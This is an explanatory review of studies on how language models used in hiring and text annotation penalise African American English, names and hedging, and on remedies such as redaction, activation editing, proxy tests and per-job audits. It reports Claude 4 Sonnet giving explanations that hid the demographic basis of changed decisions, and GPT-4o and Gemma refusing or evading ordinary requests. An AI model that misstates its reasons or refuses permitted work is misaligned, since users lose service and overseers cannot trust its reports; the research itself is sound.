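In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Petter Törnberg tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on both names and dialect. In the names experiment, the models read short self-introductions that gave a name and a few harmless details, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home." Each introduction appeared once with a White name and once with a minority name of the same gender. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was hireable.

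For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 of these introductions in both AAVE and Standard American English. The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers changed, in percentage points, averaged over the 19 models.

| Question | Black name instead of White name | AAVE instead of Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
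| Is this an educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 | −77.4 |

Black names raised the share of "hireable" answers in all 19 models, but the increase was not significant in any single model. If names had no effect and the models were independent, the chance that all 19 would show an increase would be about 1 in 500,000. The models are not independent, since they were tested on the same texts and probably trained on similar data, but the agreement still suggests a small real advantage for Black names. Arab names had a larger advantage of 7.6 points, and Hispanic names had none.

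Models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined and slightly more aggressive, and people with Asian names as more intelligent but less like leaders. Hiding names could therefore help some minority applicants when an employer asks a model about self-discipline or leadership, even if the same model favours those names when asked whom to hire.

The drop in "hireable" answers for AAVE was significant in 14 of the 19 models. The most extreme results came from Llama 4 Maverick, which described the tone as professional in 94% of its answers about the standard texts and none of those about the AAVE texts. Its share of "hireable" answers fell from 81% to 54%. It also answered "yes" to a question about prison for 22% of the AAVE texts and none of the standard ones.

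### Does training correct only the bias that is easy to see?

Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can easily find. If a model scores "Lakisha" below "Emily" on the same text, the bias is obvious, and training may remove or even reverse it. A penalty for dialect is harder to notice, so it may remain after training. This fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that post-training increases the advantage of candidates whose race is stated as Black.

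Hofmann and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation after comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives that the models linked with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the adjectives they linked with AAVE hardly changed, moving from −1.15 to −1.03. The researchers point out that common sets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. But the two models differ in more than feedback, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

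A more direct test is to measure a model before and after training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning to What?* with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to produce the kind people preferred. In one run on Llama 3, almost every trait's association with AAVE shifted by about the same amount, so the pattern of good and bad traits did not change. Associations with stated race were easier to change than those with AAVE.

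This supports the idea that ordinary training leaves dialect bias in place, but two other results complicate it. Llama 3 linked AAVE with both very bad and very good traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones. And when the researchers named the race, all the models they compared still favoured negative traits for African Americans, so preference training does not automatically fix bias even when race is named. The researchers also trained their models far less than commercial developers do.

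Training may even bias models against a dialect. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training, so that the language model learns to write high-scoring answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on texts that software had translated into AAVE, which they call African American Language. On average, the reward models were 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the answer people had preferred when the texts were in AAVE than when they were in the original wording, and all 17 gave the AAVE versions lower scores.

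The result was different for 2,365 pairs of human-written texts: nine of the reward models scored AAVE significantly higher and six scored it significantly lower, mostly by small amounts. The translation software may have produced awkward sentences that the reward models scored lower for reasons unrelated to dialect. However, the human-written texts were mostly tweets, which reward models do not normally score.

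*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that artificial AAVE has the opposite problem, making dialect effects look smaller than they are. In an example from a real tweet, the writer had just used AAVE, but five of six models still assigned a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room" as the continuation. This comparison measures which wording a model predicts, not how it judges the writer.

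### What would happen if an employer hid the names?

Hiding names from models like those Törnberg tested could remove a small advantage for Black applicants while leaving a large penalty for writing in AAVE. If the effects of name and dialect simply add up, a Black applicant who writes in AAVE gains 3.1 points from the name and loses 30.5 from the dialect, which leaves them 27.4 points behind a White applicant who writes in Standard American English. Hiding the names would widen the gap to 30.5 points, because dialect would still act as a proxy for race.

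A Black applicant who writes in Standard American English would lose only the 3.1 points, so the effect on the average gap depends on how many applicants write in dialect. Assuming no White applicants use AAVE, Black applicants are behind on average, even with names visible, if more than about 10% of them use it (3.1 divided by 30.5). If fewer do, they are slightly ahead with names visible and slightly behind once the employer hides the names.

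This is an inference, because the experiment did not combine different names with different dialects. A Black name might reduce a model's penalty for AAVE or increase it. Hiding the name could also lead the model to rely more on dialect in its place.

The penalty in real screening is also likely to be smaller than 30.5 points. Törnberg used AAVE features wherever the grammar allowed, including habitual *be*, double negatives, *ain't*, *gon'* for the future, and leaving out *is* or *are*. Hofmann and colleagues found that stereotypes grew stronger as a text contained more such features, so an applicant who uses one or two would probably lose less. There were also only fifteen introductions, so an odd phrase in one or two of them could noticeably change the average.

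Formal résumés seldom contain features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Many are lists of phrases rather than full sentences, so they don't reveal habitual *be* or a missing *is*, and many AAVE speakers switch to Standard American English when they write to an employer.

The largest gap, for professional tone, is also the hardest to interpret, because the question is partly about how formal a text is. A person could call a text informal without thinking less of its writer, and a model may be doing the same. The answers about whether the writer is "hireable" or intelligent are better evidence of unfair treatment. AAVE lowered the share of "yes" answers about intelligence by 17.9 points, and informal grammar is no reason to think someone less intelligent.

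Presenting the texts in batches may also have enlarged the gaps. In the dialect experiment, each model read ten texts at a time, drawn at random from both dialects, so almost every batch mixed the two. The contrast could have made the AAVE texts stand out more than they would have on their own.

### Comparing texts side by side

Kondapally and colleagues tested the effect of such contrasts directly in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, using the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first alone and then next to its translation.

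Cohen's *d* measures the gap here as the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated tweets alone, they rated Standard American English as more articulate, with a gap between 0.59 and 0.69. For determination, a trait that employers value, the gap was below 0.2 in every model.

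Side-by-side comparison widened most of the gaps. They grew by 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3, which then had large gaps for every trait except determination. But when the researchers tried other versions of Llama, comparison did not consistently increase the bias. Depending on the model, asking it to choose between two cover letters may therefore produce a larger dialect penalty than asking it to score each letter separately.

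Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. If training had taught the models to avoid visible bias, the label should have reduced the gaps. The label reduced them for two models that rated tweets one at a time, but in side-by-side comparisons it widened them for DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model.

This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were much more positive when the prompt mentioned African Americans. The results may differ because those prompts named a race, while a label such as "AAVE" names a dialect. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

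### When dialect makes little difference, or helps

Stating an identity can be worse for a person than writing in dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to complete about 2,200 sentences on race, religion, politics and gender. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black", and others used AAVE without such a statement.

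Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said they were Black than one who said they were White. Writing the request in AAVE instead of Standard American English raised refusals by only 0.6 points. Most of these "refusals" were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and Qwen never refused. However, answers to AAVE requests were slightly more negative in tone.

This result fits the idea that training makes models react to explicit mentions of race and overlook dialect, but here the reaction hurt the people it was presumably meant to protect. The result is weak evidence about hiring, because the models were answering users rather than judging them. The AAVE condition also relied on a single sentence that the researchers wrote with a language model's help.

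A dialect can also be an advantage. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) compared Standard American English with AAVE, Nigerian Standard English (the formal variety used by institutions) and Nigerian Pidgin (a widely spoken vernacular that many people look down on). They gave ten open models 260 statements in all four varieties and measured how strongly each model linked the speaker with adjectives that matter to a landlord, neighbour or roommate.

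When assessing tenants, the models linked speakers of Nigerian Standard English more with positive adjectives such as "reliable", and less with negative ones, than speakers of Standard American English. They were about 20% more likely to assign a given negative adjective to speakers of Pidgin than to people who made the same statement in Standard American English. For speakers of AAVE, the main effect was that the models assigned positive adjectives less often.

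Both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality, so nationality alone cannot explain why models treated them so differently. Abdullah and Orji think prestige also matters. But people wrote the American texts, while a language model wrote the Nigerian ones and two native speakers checked them. The models may have favored the smoother prose.

Unfamiliarity may also play a part. AAVE and Pidgin were much harder for the models to predict than the two standard varieties, and the models associated more negative adjectives with the varieties that were harder to predict. The correlation was 0.92, but it comes from only four averages, one for each variety. The effects were also small, only modestly larger than the differences the researchers got by changing something trivial, such as whether a person liked red or blue.

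### How applicants speak in interviews

Employers are most likely to encounter dialect in interviews, because people usually speak less formally than they write. A transcript can also reveal habits of speech that are not part of any dialect. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) studied one such habit, hedging with phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". They prepared two answers to each of 100 interview questions, with the same content but hedges in only one, and had seven models score them out of 5.

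Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower. The models cited a lack of detail to justify their decisions in about 91% of the hedged interviews and 80% of the confident ones, although the content was the same.

Hedging is a weak proxy for gender, however. The researchers cite a study in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in job interviews and men used 20.3. Suppose that, in a similar ratio, 55% of women's answers and 50% of men's were hedged. A penalty of 0.67 points for hedging would then create an average gap of only about 0.03 points between women and men. Even a large penalty creates only a small gap between groups that hedge almost equally often, though it still hurts everyone who hedges.

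In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) used transcripts of real people answering interview questions, 99 from India and 95 from the UK. They replaced names, cities and similar details with placeholders, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score each transcript. The Indian applicants scored lower than the UK applicants for hireability, overall impression and storytelling. After the researchers accounted for sentence length, vocabulary, readability and hedging, the gap in hireability was still 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Hedging had no significant effect, unlike in the experiment with prepared answers.

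By contrast, GPT-4o's scores did not differ reliably when the researchers put names suggesting different genders, castes and regions of India into 50 of the Indian transcripts. They did not try British names, so the test does not show whether GPT-4o would score an applicant lower for having an Indian name rather than a British one.

The 0.44-point gap is between two groups that differed in more than their English. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The speech-recognition software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Rao and colleagues acknowledge these problems. To find out whether Indian English itself lowers scores, researchers would need to compare scores for the same answers in both varieties, as in a matched-guise test.

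## What can be done besides deleting names

Deleting an applicant's name leaves dialect, colleges, clubs and other proxies in the application. To reduce their effect, an employer can delete or rewrite more of the text, tell the model to ignore identity, or change how the model represents race and gender internally. The employer can also leave the text alone and check the model's decisions group by group.

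| Method | What it can remove | Main cost | How well researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete more details | Proxies that the employer thinks to list | Useful information about applicants | Well for what the text still reveals, poorly for decisions |
| Rewrite prose in a standard form | Dialect and personal style | Possible changes in meaning | Hardly at all |
| Tell the model to ignore identity | Little or nothing in realistic tests | Almost none | Several experiments |
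| Edit the model's internals | Effects of names and of at least one proxy | Some general ability, and shifts in how many applicants pass | One detailed experiment on open models |
| Test proxies and outcomes by group | Nothing directly, but it shows where to act | Collecting data on applicants' groups | One very large study of real applications |

### Deleting more than the name

The best-documented attempt to delete more than names comes from criminal justice. A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report without names, mentions of race or ethnicity, or descriptions of skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, the redaction software they developed to do this. It deletes everything the law lists, along with hair and eye colour, addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses and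 landmarks. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

To measure how much each rule hides, the researchers took 1,445 police reports that stated the race of the one person arrested. A language model rated how strongly many kinds of clue in each report, such as clothing, religion, vehicles and manner of speaking, suggested that the person was not White. A simple classifier then used these ratings to predict whether the person was White, first with all the ratings and then without those for the clues each rule deletes. The AUCs below compare only people arrested in the same county, because a prosecutor always knows the county.

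| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the deletions the law requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's additional deletions | 0.627 |
| Only the alleged offence, the county's population and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

The last row is the practical minimum, since a prosecutor has to know the alleged offence. Measured against that minimum, the legally required deletions remove about 41% of the information about race, and bc2's longer list removes about 66%. Hiding locations therefore helps, but about a third of the information remains.

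These figures assume that the software deletes every detail on its list, but 6.7% of the narratives in a separate sample kept at least one. The language model also seems to have read the full reports before the researchers dropped any ratings. If a name influenced how the model rated someone's clothing, the figures overstate what the redacted text reveals.

Walia and colleagues deliberately left some clues in. A victim's words in African American Vernacular English may hint at the race of the people involved, but a prosecutor needs to know exactly what the victim said. Employers face the same problem with interview answers and writing samples.

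There is less evidence on whether this kind of redaction changes decisions. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot in the district attorney's office of a large American county. Prosecutors recorded a preliminary decision based on the redacted report, then read all the evidence and made a final one. They had to explain any change in writing. Charging rates hardly changed, but the researchers had found little racial bias in that office beforehand, so redaction had little to correct.

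Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a larger randomised trial of the two-stage procedure, planned for about 49,000 cases. They wanted to measure racial gaps and find out whether prosecutors would charge more people overall, perhaps because prosecutors feel less empathy for someone without a name. In September 2026 Walia and colleagues wrote that they had finished a randomised trial, presumably this one, but did not give the results.

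The two-stage procedure could also suit hiring. A recruiter who saw the full application in the second stage could make allowances for a career gap, which recruiters in the French trial could not do once names were hidden. An employer using a language model could score both the redacted and full versions and have a person review any application whose scores differ. Reading the full version would reintroduce bias, however, so the employer would need to track which applicants gain from it.

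Deleting hobbies from a résumé seldom removes anything relevant to the job, but deleting languages, colleges or professional awards often does. An employer could go further and keep only a standard list of skills and experience. The closest evidence for this comes from Gothenburg, where an anonymous application form left out schools and cover letters and nearly closed the interview gap for non-Western applicants. But people read those forms, and a language model might respond differently.

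Rewriting can hide dialect, which deletion cannot do without removing the whole text. Sharma proposes a system in which one program flags text that reveals the writer's group and another removes the clues, for example by rewriting it in a "standard" dialect. He adds that researchers have done little to check whether rewriting into Standard American English preserves the meaning. The rewriting program should not see the applicant's name either, because the models in the German résumé experiment added new clues to gender when they saw a name.

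### Telling the model to ignore identity

Telling a model to ignore race and gender takes almost no effort, and it seems to work in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks tested whether it still works under more realistic conditions. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names and pronouns to suggest Black or White men and women, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every request included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

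In the simplest version, four open models showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

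Asking these commercial models to reason before answering closed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. Across all the tests, the largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points with a single instruction. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates and women.

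Gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities.

An employer who checked for bias by reading the models' explanations would have missed it. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and it never mentioned race or gender as a reason. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé. Both explanations listed the candidate's long experience as a strength and the résumé's format as a weakness.

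Karvonen and Marks conclude that realistic details make otherwise effective instructions fail. But the simple test may have been unlikely to reveal a gap in the first place. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in that test, so few candidates were borderline. With the added details, Mistral accepted only 40%. The instructions may never have removed the preference, even when it seemed to be gone. Because every request included an instruction, the experiment does not show whether the gaps would have been larger without one.

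The Japanese experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues tested models with and without an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender and not to guess gender from the name. On a ten-point scale, female names scored 0.162 points higher than male names without the instruction and 0.137 points higher with it, a change small enough to be chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, the advantage for women was statistically significant only with the instruction. The 2026 study in PNAS likewise found that asking models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing.

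An employer should not rely on an instruction alone. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, and another might do better, but Karvonen and Marks tried four wordings and still found large gaps.

Deleting the name removes its effect, but putting a placeholder in its place can make a model refuse the request. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a placeholder for a private person, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. In the other four models, the placeholder did not noticeably change scores overall. Employers should test a placeholder before using it, especially if their software might treat a refusal as a rejection.

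### Editing the model's internals

With instructions alone, the model can still recognise an applicant's race or gender. *Affine concept editing*, which Karvonen and Marks adapted from earlier work, is meant to stop that information from affecting the answer.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each stage of processing, called a layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Like an embedding, an activation can be pictured as an arrow. If text about Black people and text about White people consistently produce arrows that differ in one direction, that direction carries information about race.

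Karvonen and Marks looked for this direction at each layer, then removed the differences along it:

1. They gave the model short invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that differed in the person's race. They averaged the activations for each group to get two lists, **r**₊ and **r**₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its standard deviation, *σ*, so that numbers that vary a lot would not dominate. They then rescaled the result to a length of 1, which gave the race direction **u**:

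   **d** = (**r**₊ − **r**₋) / (*σ* + 0.0001), and **u** = **d** / length of **d**

3. They found the point halfway between the two groups along that direction. The dot product **r** · **u** measures how far an arrow **r** extends along **u**:

   *b* = ½ (**r**₊ · **u** + **r**₋ · **u**)

4. When the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation **v** to that halfway point:

   **v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

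They repeated these steps for gender and applied both edits to every token at every layer.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose each activation has two numbers, **u** is (0.6, 0.8), and the two groups average 10 and 4 along **u**, so *b* is 7. An activation of (10, 5) extends 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10 units along **u**, which is 3 more than *b*. Subtracting 3 × **u** gives (8.2, 2.6), which extends 7 units. The part of the activation at right angles to **u** stays the same.

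A simpler method sets the distance along **u** to zero instead of to the halfway point. That worked for two of the models but badly damaged the two Gemma-3 models, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

In the realistic tests, editing reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. Before editing, gaps had reached 7.6 points in the college test and a test with a highly selective employer. Editing also worked on a proxy for race, membership of alumni groups from historically Black colleges. The models had favoured these members in the college test, and editing removed most of this preference even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction.

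This suggests that the models were using the college as a clue to race. If they had favoured Howard over Georgetown for its reputation, neutralising race should have made little difference. For the same reason, the method may not work on a proxy that affects a model's output directly, such as a dialect that the model rates lower because it looks informal. Karvonen and Marks did not test dialect.

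Editing also has side effects. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
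| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three of the models lost little general ability, while Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points and its acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main cause of such changes, cannot explain all of that rise. If half the candidates are White and the racial gap is 12 points, raising the acceptance rate of White candidates to that of Black candidates would lift the overall rate by 6 points. Closing the gender gap, which was generally smaller, would add less. The edit must also have made the model more lenient, so an employer would need to reset the pass mark.

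Most employers could not use the method with a commercial chatbot, because it requires access to the model's activations. It may also be less reliable than these results suggest. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that used a different editing method, cut bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt changed. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. If the edit succeeds, the model can no longer use an applicant's background to interpret the rest of the file, so the edit could cause the same harm as hiding names did in France.

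### Testing individual details for proxies

An employer can keep group labels out of its decisions and still use them to look for proxies. Sharma's *distributional proxy test* asks whether any value of a detail, such as membership of a particular club, points strongly to one group. It flags the detail if the group's share among people with that value is at least

*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

Here *π* is the group's share of all applicants. The value must be *B* times as common inside the group as outside it, and the employer chooses *B*.

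With *B* set to 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of all applicants, but 37% for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would almost never flag a proxy for the smaller group, because a value would have to be about 614 times as common inside the group as outside it to be flagged.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and a club has 40 members, 16 of them from that minority. The test flags the club because 40% of its members are from the minority. But because the club is so small, the correlation between club membership and minority status is only 0.14, and an employer who checked correlations might ignore the club. In Sharma's simulations, correlation and other common measures also missed rare but revealing details.

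The test can miss proxies that work only in combination. Each of the ten hobbies in the earlier table has a 60/40 split, so it is only 1.5 times as common in one group as in the other, far below 19. But having all ten is about 58 times as common. A flagged detail may also have no effect on decisions, so an employer should compare the scores of applications that are identical except for that detail.

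Sharma also suggests adjusting the values of a flagged detail, instead of deleting it, until none of them points strongly to a group. He tried this on census data from California, where having little education was a proxy for one racial category. Deleting education lowered an income-prediction program's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. With one type of adjustment, stronger settings recovered between 51% and 89% of that loss. The method works on numbers in a table, so it does not transfer directly to prose. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

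Some economists go further and argue for including the group itself when a program learns from past records. The program learns separate weights for the group and the proxies, then treats every new applicant as if they had the average value for group membership. In the earlier example, where past recruiters took 4 points off minority applicants and half of all applicants belonged to the minority, it would take 2 points off everyone. Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of "Race Blind" Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* summarises Yang and Dobbie's version of the argument, which they tested on New York City court data from 2008 to 2013. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a similar method in 2011.

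Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that a program predicting how college applicants will do can be more accurate if it knows their race, because the same school record can predict different results for different groups. The college can then decide openly how much weight to give diversity, instead of making the predictions less accurate by hiding race. The US Supreme Court has since ruled against race-conscious admissions, and employers who treated applicants differently by race would also face legal trouble. Both methods apply to programs trained on an employer's own records, not to ready-made language models.

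### Checking decisions job by job

Deleting every identity cue does not guarantee similar results for different groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database.

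The programs scored only how people played, not their names or résumés. About 40% of applicants separately reported their race, which the researchers used to compare results. They applied American regulators' *four-fifths rule*, which flags a group if its pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Across all jobs together, the programs recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is high enough to pass the test for bias. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately, 10.6% of jobs failed for Black applicants and 5.3% failed for Asian applicants. More than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to jobs that failed. If the programs had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those jobs as often as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would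 have been recommended.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how averages can hide such gaps with the example of a program that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 70% of Black applicants for the warehouse job and 30% for the finance job, and 50% of White applicants for each. If equal numbers of each group apply for each job, both groups have an overall pass rate of 50%, even though the ratio of Black to White pass rates for the finance job is 0.6.

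The gaps appeared even though pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each program before use. Some ways of playing may have been proxies for race, especially if the programs learned from current employees who were mostly from one group. But Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell how much of each gap was unfair. The results also come from games and may not apply to language models that read résumés.

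When employers share a vendor, applicants can find a disadvantage harder to escape. Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the audit of 108 large American companies, which did not all rely on one vendor. If many employers use the same language model, an applicant whose dialect or college lowers the model's rating could similarly be at a disadvantage with all of them.

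Checking each job requires many applicants whose demographic group is known. The jobs in this study attracted about 2,400 applications on average, and the researchers excluded jobs where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. A small employer could instead run paired tests on the model it uses, with realistic details about the job and company in the prompt.

### The law

In the United States, deleting names lowers an employer's risk of a disparate-treatment claim but does not protect it from a disparate-impact claim. Failing the four-fifths rule can prompt an investigation but does not prove that the employer broke the law. A 2025 executive order put disparate-impact claims under scrutiny, and in May 2026 Bommasani and colleagues considered its effect on employment law still unclear. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but employers have considerable freedom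 to decide whether the rule covers them. The city's guidance also appears to let vendors pool results from different employers, which could hide gaps in particular jobs. A 2024 Illinois law forbids employers to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups when they use AI in hiring. Also in 2024, a federal judge ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that an applicant could sue a vendor of screening software, not just the employers who used it. The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk and lets their developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sharma notes that no one has definitively established whether American law lets developers use group labels in this way, even if the finished system never receives them.
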